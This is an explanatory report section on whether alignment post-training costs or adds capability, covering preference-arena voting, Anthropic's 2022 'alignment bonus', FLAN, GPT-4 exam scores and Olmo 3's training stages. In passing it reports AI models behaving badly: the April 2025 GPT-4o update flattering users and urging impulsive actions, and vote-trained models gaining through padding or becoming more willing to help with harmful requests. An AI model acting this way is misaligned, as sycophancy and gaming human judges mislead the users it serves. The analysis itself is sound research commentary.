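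The adjustment can also remove real quality. A longer answer may win because it includes a necessary step, and the regression can't separate that from padding. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined how much the adjustment matters, using 137,293 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, the French government's version of the arena. With length, formatting and language all in the regression, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% better odds, enough to turn an even contest into a 53% chance of winning. Greater variety of vocabulary was associated with 17% better odds. These effects are modest, but the full adjustment moved 36 of the models by ten places or more. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, which uses a simpler adjustment, GPT-5.3 was 47th without style control and first with it.

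Adjusting the ranking for style did not bring it closer to tests of capability, as it should have if style were mainly a distraction. For the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation with the raw votes was 0.72. The correlation fell to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and to 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven capability measures that Zilinskas and colleagues checked, though each difference could be due to chance. A possible explanation is that better models also format their answers better. Settling this would take an experiment that changes the formatting but not the content.

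In the same votes, formatting may have mattered most to people in a hurry. Bold text was associated with 16% better odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 3% better odds after a longer conversation, while the figure for vocabulary hardly changed. However, users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

### Preference and correctness side by side

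A correlation of 0.72 means that votes carry a good deal of information about which models are more capable. But training a particular model to win more votes won't necessarily make it more capable. RSI Arena is useful here because it measured both votes and capability before and after such training.

Ten AI agents each post-trained the same 30-billion-parameter base model. Huang and colleagues tested the resulting models on 20 benchmarks, and visitors compared them in blind votes. For each of 12 capability benchmarks, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own post-trained version each model had closed, and they used the median as the model's progress score. At this stage, progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, although the model that scored best on a mathematics competition ranked eighth of ten in the votes. The longer answer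 won 72% of the decisive votes.

Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA's model in the style-adjusted ratings. The median gain was 28 points, which would raise a 50% win rate to 54%. Median benchmark progress rose by only two percentage points, and models with larger gains among voters did not tend to have larger gains on benchmarks (the correlation was −0.19). With only ten models, that correlation is compatible with no relationship or even a moderate positive one, but it doesn't support the idea that votes and capability rise together.

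The result is hard to interpret because the model that gained most also gave much longer answers. Its expected share of wins against NVIDIA's model, adjusted for style, rose from about 23% to 45% as its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Some of the extra length was probably useful, since many questions need more than 61 tokens. Another model lost 18 percentage points of benchmark progress, mostly because its answers no longer ended in a format the scoring programs could read. That model also became far more willing to help with harmful requests.

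Two smaller experiments compared preference and correctness on the same answers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) took pairs of answers in a similar style and added one to three factual errors to one answer in each pair. Annotators called 18% of the pairs a tie and picked the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people's choices matched an AI judge's correctness scores in 41 of 57 comparisons (72%), excluding 39 ties. So people usually prefer the more accurate answer when styles differ little, but they make enough mistakes that a model could learn to exploit them.

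### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the update. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had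 no specific test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the evaluation and trial results. It relied on the results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI published no figures, and because it changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up data contributed. It reported no decline in mathematics or coding. The model had become less aligned, in the sense of serving the user's interests, while the measures of approval looked favourable. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' reactions has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but they distinguish it from training on the judgments of paid annotators, which is how OpenAI built InstructGPT.

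### When preference is the right measure

Many requests, such as those for open-ended writing or brainstorming, have no single correct answer. If people who know what a wedding speech is for consistently prefer one draft to another, it is hard to say in what sense the other draft could be better. Clear formatting also makes an answer better when someone has to read it quickly. For such tasks, a higher win rate is close to a real improvement, even if scores on factual tests stay the same.

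Advice is harder to judge because people can like an answer immediately but find out only months later whether it was good. If they vote right away, they may favor reassuring answers. The preferences that matter are those of people who understand the subject and have thought about the consequences. GPT-4o's expert testers fit this description better than the users in the trial did, and it was the testers who noticed a problem.

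Blind comparisons by experts, which Gudibande and colleagues recommended, can help separate substance from presentation. The experts also need enough time. In Wen and colleagues' study, competent programmers with ten minutes still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. Expert votes may also give steadier rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena, while rankings from a test with expert judges and carefully written prompts were notably more robust. A stable ranking can still reflect a shared taste for confident prose, so it helps to have experts mark errors separately from choosing the answer they prefer.

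## Anthropic's 2022 finding that large models gain and small models lose

Judges can prefer a convincing mistake, but a test with an answer key can be scored without them. In April 2022, researchers at Anthropic reported that RLHF raised their larger models' scores on such tests and lowered their smaller models' scores. They called the gain an "alignment bonus". The work built on a study from four months earlier, in which the company tried to align models mainly with a prompt.

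### A prompt of sample conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They started with the simplest method available, prompting. Two of them wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. A base model given this prompt usually answers as that assistant would. None of the conversations included the assistant refusing a harmful request.

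A prompt this long uses up space that the model could give to the user's own text, and it adds computation to every reply. The team therefore also tried "context distillation", which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. If C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training, then training pushes down

D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

This is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions with the prompt and the new model's predictions without it, and it is zero when the two match. Fine-tuning on the text of the prompt would have a different effect, which Askell and colleagues illustrated with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on the list learns to predict similar lists, and nothing in that training would make it begin at 64.

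The team used seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. In context distillation, the largest model supplied the prompted predictions for all seven, so the small models learned to imitate a much bigger one.

For programming, Askell and colleagues tested versions of the models with extra training on Python. They used HumanEval, in which a model is given the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the code it writes is then run. They also used QuixBugs problems, rewritten in the same form. Adding the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse on both tests but the 13-billion and 52-billion models noticeably better. On Lambada, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, the prompt and context distillation both slightly lowered scores, and the drop didn't depend much on model size.

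In the coding comparison, the researchers added the 14-conversation prompt and also phrased each problem as a request to the assistant, whose reply opened by saying that it had tested the function and knew it was correct. That opening may account for some of the gain. The Lambada loss is also hard to interpret, because changing the passages' spacing and punctuation moved scores much more than the prompt did.

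Askell and colleagues thought the prompt confused the smaller models. They also warned that stronger alignment methods might reduce performance even in large models.

### Feedback from conversations

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried one of those stronger methods. Crowd workers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the worse one.

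| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled 52B model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same kind of model, showing the best of several replies (usually 16) as scored by an early preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about once a week | 22,000 | none |

Most of the experiments used only the first two sets, about 140,000 comparisons. The workers' choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, below the 77% in OpenAI's summarisation study. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work. Feedback like this seems unlikely to have taught a model much science or history, so any gain on knowledge tests needs another explanation.

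The preference models first trained on public rankings, such as votes on Stack Exchange answers. They then trained on the feedback comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness together, although the two goals conflicted.

The reinforcement learning had fewer safeguards against lost abilities than InstructGPT's. Bai and colleagues didn't mix in any pretraining text, and they penalised drift from the starting model with a weight of only 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points of preference score, about enough to move a win rate from 50% to 52.5%. They suspected they could have dropped the penalty altogether. They also skipped supervised fine-tuning on written responses and started from the context-distilled models, so any difference between the final models and the base models includes the effect of context distillation.

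### Seven benchmarks, with and without examples

Bai and colleagues averaged scores on seven tests:

- MMLU has exam questions from many school, university and professional subjects.
- ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge have school science questions.
- OpenBookQA has science questions that combine a basic fact with common sense.
- HellaSwag and Lambada test how well a model continues a passage.
- TriviaQA asks for facts.

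When prompts included no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average score for small models and raised it for the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models. Bai and colleagues called the small models' losses "severe". The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA. TriviaQA may be an exception because it depends heavily on which facts a model remembers, and understanding a question better doesn't supply a missing fact.

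With a few worked examples in the prompt, the large models did about as well before RLHF as after it. The tax was therefore negative in the zero-shot test and roughly zero in the few-shot test. The simplest explanation is that worked examples and RLHF both give a large model a clearer idea of the task, and that the examples did this more effectively. Bai and colleagues hoped that a truly helpful model would eventually do as well without examples as a base model does with them, but said their own models were still very far from this.

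The paper puts the change from tax to bonus at about 10 billion parameters. The closest models on either side had 2.7 billion and 13 billion, so the change could have come anywhere between those sizes, and only two models had more than 10 billion.

InstructGPT's results also suggest that size alone doesn't prevent an alignment tax. The 175-billion-parameter version is more than three times as big as Anthropic's largest model, yet when trained with reinforcement learning alone, it showed a clear tax even when given worked examples. The 1.3-billion-parameter version, with pretraining text mixed into its training, showed almost none. The two companies used different data, starting points and mostly different tests, so these results don't refute Anthropic's. But they do mean that developers can't assume large models will avoid the tax or that small ones won't.

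### Better code from feedback without code

Bai and colleagues also gave models with extra training on Python the same RLHF as the others. The crowd workers weren't told to ask about programming and most of them probably knew little about it, so the feedback contained hardly any code. On HumanEval with one try per problem, RLHF again made the small models worse and the large ones better.

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's answers less varied, which can help when the model gets one try and hurt when it gets many. The comparison also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and top-p, which excludes the least likely words. Settings that suit a base model may not suit the RLHF model.

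Bai and colleagues tested the 52-billion-parameter models at five temperatures, each with two values of top-p. For each model and each number of tries from 1 to 100, they used the best of the ten combinations. The RLHF model outscored the base code model at every number of tries.

This is stronger evidence than a better score on a single try. If RLHF had only made the model more consistent, the base model should have caught up as the number of tries grew, but after 100 tries it hadn't. On its own, this would suggest that RLHF enabled the model to solve problems that the base model could never or almost never solve.

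But when the researchers gave the base code model a prompt like the one from 2021, with a couple of coding examples, it did slightly better than the RLHF model, so the ability must have been there before RLHF. Testing a base model with a plain prompt can apparently underestimate its ability, even with 100 tries. Bai and colleagues described the gains from RLHF as modest, and they found no advantage over the base code model when the prompt contained buggy code.

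### Did the small models get a fair test?

Almost all the feedback concerned replies from 52-billion-parameter models. Bai and colleagues noted that this may have helped the large models, because the preference models were trained on text like theirs. Much smaller models write differently, and preference models score unfamiliar text less reliably. Training was also less stable for the smaller models. The team cut some runs short, and left the 3-billion-parameter code model out of the coding results because it was hard to train.

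Crowd workers still liked the small models more after RLHF than before, so the feedback helped them somewhat. But the small models may have lost some of their benchmark points because they learned from feedback on another model's writing. To test this, the researchers would have had to collect a new set of comparisons for each model size.

The format of the multiple-choice questions could easily have exaggerated the difference between large and small models. Bai and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, which tended to raise large models' scores and lower small models' scores. They warned that this made some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grew. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) notes that models below about 2 billion parameters often struggle with this format, and cites one that began to beat random guessing on MMLU only after training on 6 trillion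 tokens. Anthropic's models had trained on 400 billion, so the smallest were probably guessing on many questions. The format was used both before and after RLHF, so it can't have produced a bonus by itself.

### Why would size matter?

Bai and colleagues suggested that RLHF improves coding by making a model better at following instructions in general. They also expected large models to lose less, because earlier research had found that larger models learn more efficiently from fine-tuning and forget less of their earlier training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites later work in which the alignment tax behaves like forgetting and averaging model weights reduces the tax.

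Less forgetting can explain why a large model avoids a loss, but it can't explain a gain. For that, something has to improve, and easier access to existing abilities fits the evidence best. The two effects can be combined in a rough formula:

T = F − A

Here F is the performance a model loses through forgetting or other damage, and A is the performance it gains from easier access to its abilities. A small model has few abilities to bring out, so A is small and F is larger. A large model has more to bring out and forgets less, so T can be negative. Worked examples should shrink A, because they already make the task clear to the base model. With them, T was about zero for Anthropic's large models, which suggests that F was small too, though a remaining gain could also have cancelled out a loss.

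The paper has some indirect evidence on whether RLHF taught new skills. For much of training, the preference score rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Bai and colleagues explained this with a short argument. Suppose training changes the model's behaviour by a small amount δ. The KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so at first it grows as δ². The starting model wasn't already at a peak of the preference score, so the score grows in proportion to δ. Therefore

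gain in preference score ∝ √D_KL

and four times the drift buys only twice the gain. The pattern suggests that most of RLHF took place close to the original model. Bai and colleagues proposed using this region to define what it means to focus a model on behaviour it already has, as opposed to teaching it new skills, though they admitted that the distinction might be ill-defined. It's an interesting proposal but weak evidence about benchmarks, since the relationship concerns preference scores and a small change could still add a skill.

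A more direct comparison tested RLHF against a method without reinforcement learning, in which a context-distilled model wrote 64 replies and a preference model picked one. The researchers estimated, very roughly, that people liked replies from the best RLHF models about as much as those from this method, or somewhat more. Evidently the context-distilled model could already write many of the replies that people liked, and RLHF made it produce them on the first try.

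One reader proposed a more ambitious explanation in *[Linkpost] A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum about the 2021 paper. On this view, stronger models have better internal models of human values, and a few well-chosen updates can connect those values to what the model writes. This might explain why larger models become harmless more easily, but not why they write better Python functions, which requires understanding the request but not much understanding of values.

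### Have later models repeated the pattern?

Small models in later comparisons mostly haven't lost ground, although these comparisons are not close replications. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models on MMLU, with five worked examples. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion gained between five and nine points. Mistral and the 3-billion and 7-billion Qwen models stayed level or lost less than two points. All of these models are below Anthropic's 10-billion threshold and should have lost ground if the 2022 pattern were general. The models whose weights changed more in post-training tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.82). The amount and kind of post-training may therefore matter more than size, but eight models are too few to settle it.

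In mathematics, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports nearly the reverse of Anthropic's pattern. On Math-500, a set of harder problems, instruction tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 29.0% to 67.2%, while large base models often matched or beat their tuned versions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, several large base models came out ahead when each model had eight worked examples and 20 tries per problem:

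| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | T, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 95.4% | 91.5% | +3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.1% | 95.8% | +1.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 97.9% | 95.8% | +2.1 |

These conditions favour base models, because the examples make the task clear and having 20 tries helps models whose answers vary more. Anthropic found that large models gained when tested without worked examples, so the large models' results here contradict its finding less than they seem to. The small models' gains are harder to reconcile with the 2022 result. They probably arise because developers now include a lot of mathematics in post-training, whereas Anthropic's feedback came from ordinary conversation.

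*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models benefited less from RLHF than smaller ones when the reward model stayed the same.

Training on Anthropic's published feedback data can still cause an alignment tax in fairly small models. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a run in which a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost an average of 5.35 points across five benchmarks after training on the full dataset. However, the model had already been through its developer's post-training, so it had probably gained most of the benefit of easier access to its existing abilities and had more to lose.

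Bai and colleagues applied one alignment recipe to base models over a wide range of sizes, and none of these comparisons does the same. In Canale's October 2026 survey of how alignment changes with scale, the two Anthropic papers are the only listed cases of a tax that shrinks or turns into a bonus as models grow. Canale proposes measuring the capability that each model loses in reaching the same safety target. Bai and colleagues instead gave every size similar training, and the models did not all end up equally helpful or harmless. Their small models may have lost more capability while gaining less alignment, in which case the benchmark averages understate how much worse the trade-off was for them.

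## Benchmark scores before and after post-training

In its 2022 study, Anthropic gave every model much the same alignment training and little else. Developers who release models usually also train them in mathematics, programming and other skills, and some publish scores from before and after post-training. Those scores cover more benchmarks and newer models than Anthropic's study, but it is harder to tell from them how much of a gain came from alignment training.

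### FLAN and Flan-PaLM

In September 2021, seven months before Anthropic reported its alignment bonus, Google researchers found a similar dependence on model size without using human feedback. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 public language datasets as instructions, such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?", and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on them to produce FLAN. OpenAI later used the same collection of tasks to train one of the models that InstructGPT outperformed.

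The researchers tested whether this training would help with kinds of task the model had not been trained on. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters and, for each cluster they tested, trained a separate model without any of that cluster's datasets. For natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, they also left out the paraphrasing cluster because the two are so similar.

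With no worked examples, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on ten of them it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had examples. The more useful comparison is with FLAN's own base model, which FLAN generally outperformed when neither had examples and matched or outperformed when only the base model had them. The tuning used about 250 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth the size of the pretraining dataset, so it probably didn't teach the model much about the world.

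Two other results suggest that FLAN had mainly learned to identify the task in a prompt. Seven of the tests involved finishing a sentence or paragraph, which a base model already does, and FLAN beat its base model on only three of them. The researchers also repeated the training without instructions, giving the model bare inputs and outputs or labelling each example with the name of its dataset. Those models did much worse on the held-out tasks, so practice on many tasks was not enough by itself.

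Instruction tuning helped models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on held-out tasks but hurt those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks left the small models no capacity for learning to follow instructions in general. The effect changed from loss to gain somewhere between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters, compared with 2.7 billion to 13 billion in Anthropic's study. FLAN's training used no preference or safety data, so the pattern that Anthropic found may have been a feature of fine-tuning at the time and not of alignment in particular.

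Google's follow-up in 2022, Flan-PaLM, applied instruction tuning to the larger PaLM model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists Flan-PaLM at 75.2% on MMLU and U-PaLM, a version of PaLM with a little extra pretraining, at 70.7%, both with five worked examples. The gap is only a rough estimate of what the tuning added, because Flan-PaLM wasn't built from U-PaLM. The report also puts Flan-PaLM's score in a column that allows tuning for the benchmark, so part of the gap may come from such tuning, a problem that affects most of these comparisons.

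### GPT-4 on exams

To find out whether RLHF had changed GPT-4's abilities, OpenAI gave the base model and the RLHF model the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including university admission tests, Advanced Placement (AP) exams for American high-school students and a sommelier's theory test. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, so T was −0.3. Scores on individual exams moved much further:

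| Exam | Base | RLHF | T, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% | −13.4 |
| AMC 12 (a mathematics competition) | 20.0% | 32.0% | −12.0 |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | −10.0 |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% | +5.2 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% | +8.9 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% | +13.3 |
| Average of all 28 | 73.7% | 74.0% | −0.3 |

The RLHF model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15, and the typical change was between five and six points. Much of this is probably chance. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, so the 12-point gain is three more correct answers. There is also no clear pattern by subject, since mathematics scores went up on two tests and down on three. If we treat the 28 exams as a sample, the spread between them gives the average change a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, which rules out a large average gain or loss but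 not a small one.

The comparison was fair to the base model because both models saw solved questions with explanations, and both wrote an explanation before choosing a multiple-choice answer. The result therefore fits Anthropic's finding that worked examples reduced the bonus to about zero. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's performance on exams comes mainly from pretraining. It didn't make the same comparison for essays and other free responses, because its prompts for them probably favoured the model trained to follow instructions.

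The base model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. OpenAI measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to each of the answer letters A to D on a subset of MMLU.

GPT-4 had almost no alignment tax on exam accuracy but a positive tax on calibration, which matters to anyone who uses the model's probabilities to decide which answers to check. A plausible reason for the worse calibration is the change in training objective. In pretraining, a model does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. RLHF rewards responses that a preference model scores highly, whether or not the probabilities stay accurate. The test didn't cover confidence that the model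 expresses in words.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method, so outsiders can't tell which part of post-training caused which change. With some newer models, they can't even compare the base and final versions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Olmo 3* that Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size at the time, has no released base model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 likewise reports mainly on the final model.

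### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, released its Olmo 3 models in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. It also released the training data, the code and a copy of the model from each stage. The "Think" versions write out their reasoning before they answer. Their post-training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning. After the first release, the team continued the reinforcement learning for another three weeks to produce Olmo 3.1.

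These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter model. A dash means that the team's tests of the base model did not include that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 43.8 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 77.6 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 88.6 |
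| MMLU | 76.2 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | – | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | – | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (obeying exact instructions) | – | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| PopQA (recalling facts) | – | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (an AI judge's preference) | – | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | – | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

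On the benchmarks that have a base score, almost all of the gain comes during supervised fine-tuning. The training examples at this stage contained long reasoning written by other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Imitating a capable model's reasoning can teach a model new methods as well as bring out ones it already had, so the jump on MATH doesn't show that the base model could already solve those problems.

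DPO then raised the scores for hard mathematics, programming, factual recall and the AI judge's preference, and lowered the score for following exact instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores changed in the same directions, rising five points on AIME 2025 and seven on LiveCodeBench and falling two on IFEval. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the changes were similar in both models and repeated runs of the same test varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on PopQA and 0.9 on IFEval.

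This is evidence, in a sense, that preference training improves capability, but the preferences did not come from people. For each prompt, Ettinger and colleagues took the better response from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a version with 0.6 billion, so Olmo mostly learned the difference between a capable model's responses and a weak one's. Further supervised training on the stronger model's reasoning had made Olmo worse, but training on the contrast between strong and weak responses still improved it. Only about 6% of the prompts came from safety datasets. The experiment shows that a technique developed for alignment can build skills, but it does not show that alignment itself does.

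Reinforcement learning helped most with following exact instructions and solving hard mathematics problems, the areas its rewards covered most heavily. About four-fifths of its 105,000 prompts were mathematics problems, programming problems or instructions that a program could check. The rest were general conversation, and an AI judge scored the responses. The longer run added nearly six points on AIME 2025, but the AI judge's preference for the model's responses fell back to its level after supervised fine-tuning. The safety score rose by almost 15 points in the same run, although the training mix had no separate safety category. Some of the conversation prompts may have covered safety, so it isn't clear what caused the rise.

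### What counts as the base score

The gap of more than 50 points on MATH exaggerates how much more the tuned model knows. The team tested the base model with a suite designed for base models, but tested the later versions with no worked examples and let them write up to 32,768 tokens, including their reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the reasoning models' responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. A base model that isn't led to work through a problem at such length is taking a harder test. The wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems is partly about how much of the difference comes from learning new methods and how much from having room to reason.

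The format of a question can also hide a model's ability. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) reports tests of an earlier OLMo model at many points during pretraining. The model showed some skill at analogies earlier in training when it only had to choose between answers than when it had to write the answer itself. Some of the apparent gain from tuning may likewise come from the model handling the format better.

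A better prompt helps, but it also affects the responses in other ways. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares Olmo 3's responses after each stage of training. The base model was unstable when asked questions directly, so the researchers gave it three worked examples. Because those examples would also teach it a formatting style, they prepared two sets with the same content, one with lists and emphasis and one with no formatting marks.

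Some developers now train base models on the kind of material once left for post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining stage, which comes before post-training, deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning. It used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total up to that point, yet the 7-billion-parameter model's average on a group of mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8. If the developers had left that material until post-training, the base model would have scored much lower and the gain from post-training would have looked much larger, although the final model might have been much the same.

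### Practising for the test

Midtraining of this kind is a form of what Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call training on the test task. The model is trained on questions like those in the benchmark, but not on the benchmark questions themselves. The researchers compare this to the advantage some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City gained by training at high altitude, and don't consider it cheating. They propose giving every model the same training of this kind before comparing scores.

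They tested 56 base models and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, when developers had begun to describe putting instruction data into pretraining. To compare models that had used the same amount of computation, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, c is the point at which accuracy rises above chance, α is how quickly it rises after that, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and ε is noise. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute.

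The newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and about 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero.

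That comparison is between two generations of base model. A second experiment tests more directly what tuning adds. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the larger models from the older generation on the practice material. At equal computation, the copies beat the untuned originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups were trained further on practice material, the difference was 0.6 points on each test.

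So practice alone, with no attempt to make a model helpful or safe, can raise its MMLU score by more than eight points, about as much as the five to nine points that some small Llama and Gemma models gained on the same test after instruction tuning. Few-shot prompts can therefore understate what a model could score with more practice. The original models were given five worked examples with every MMLU question and still scored well below their later results.

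The researchers also found evidence that, on MMLU, practice mostly improved the models' handling of multiple-choice questions. They repeated the comparison of newer and older models in a "cloze" format, where the prompt doesn't list the options and the model's answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability. The newer models' lead on MMLU fell from about 7 points to less than 1. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use the cloze format, and the newer models had almost no lead on them. When the researchers rewrote these benchmarks as multiple-choice questions, the lead grew to 11 or 12 points. The newer models therefore seem to have had little more knowledge than the older ones.

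The GSM8K result warrants more caution, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics. Giving all the models the same practice removes the newer models' advantage whether it came from familiarity with the format or from real skill, so the adjustment can't show which it was. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that their findings also hold for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

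Practice on 64,000 examples also lowered the scale at which the older models began to beat random guessing on MMLU, from about that of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to about that of a 410-million-parameter model in the same family. The size thresholds in the FLAN and Anthropic studies may therefore depend partly on how familiar each model already was with the test format.

Both GPT-4 and Olmo 3 trained on some material resembling the tests. OpenAI included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's pretraining, so the base model's score of 92% on that test is weak evidence of what pretraining on ordinary text would have achieved. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used types of instruction taken from IFEval and from the training set for a related benchmark, IFBench. Its IFBench score rose from 34.4 after DPO to 68.1 after the longer reinforcement learning run. The model got better at following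 exact instructions, but it probably improved less on the looser requests that users make.

### Skill training and safety training

Mathematics and programming made up about two-thirds of the supervised examples for Olmo 3 Think, and safety about 4%. Training on those two subjects is an obvious explanation for the large gains in mathematics and code, and it doesn't involve alignment. Training in tool use is also meant to add a skill, though it is part of post-training. The gains in following instructions and in people's preferences most plausibly come from alignment, but even there Olmo 3's developers trained the model directly on the skill that IFEval measures.

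To see what safety data does by itself, one has to add it separately. Ettinger and colleagues did this while choosing their training mix. They fine-tuned an earlier OLMo model on 100,000 examples of reasoning in mathematics, science and code, then tried adding up to 100,000 examples of one other kind at a time. These are some of the results for safety data and for ordinary conversations:

| Benchmark | Reasoning only | With safety data | With conversations |
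|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 19.0 | 33.0 | 38.5 |
| IFEval | 35.7 | 40.9 | 48.8 |
| MMLU | 52.4 | 53.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 74.6 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 35.4 | 31.7 | 28.7 |
| Average of nine benchmarks | 39.2 | 40.9 | 44.2 |

Adding safety data raised the average by 1.7 points, a small apparent negative tax, but nearly all of the gain came from AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares responses to everyday requests. Without that benchmark, the average rose by about 0.3 points, and both programming scores fell. Any conversational data is likely to help a model trained only on technical problems, because it has seen little conversation, and ordinary conversations helped more than the safety data did.

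The sign of T again depends on the baseline. T is −1.7 against the model that had only the reasoning examples, but that model also had less training. T is +3.3 against the model that had conversations instead, which is closer to a compute-matched baseline. Each mix has only one reported result, so some of either difference may be chance.

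## What users get done with chat models and with base models

Exam scores and preference votes don't measure whether a model helps people finish their tasks. To find out whether post-training helps, researchers have to give people different models and measure what they get done. Few studies have done this with both a base model and a post-trained one. An easier kind of test needs no users and checks whether a model does exactly what it is told, which users depend on.

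### Instructions that a program can check

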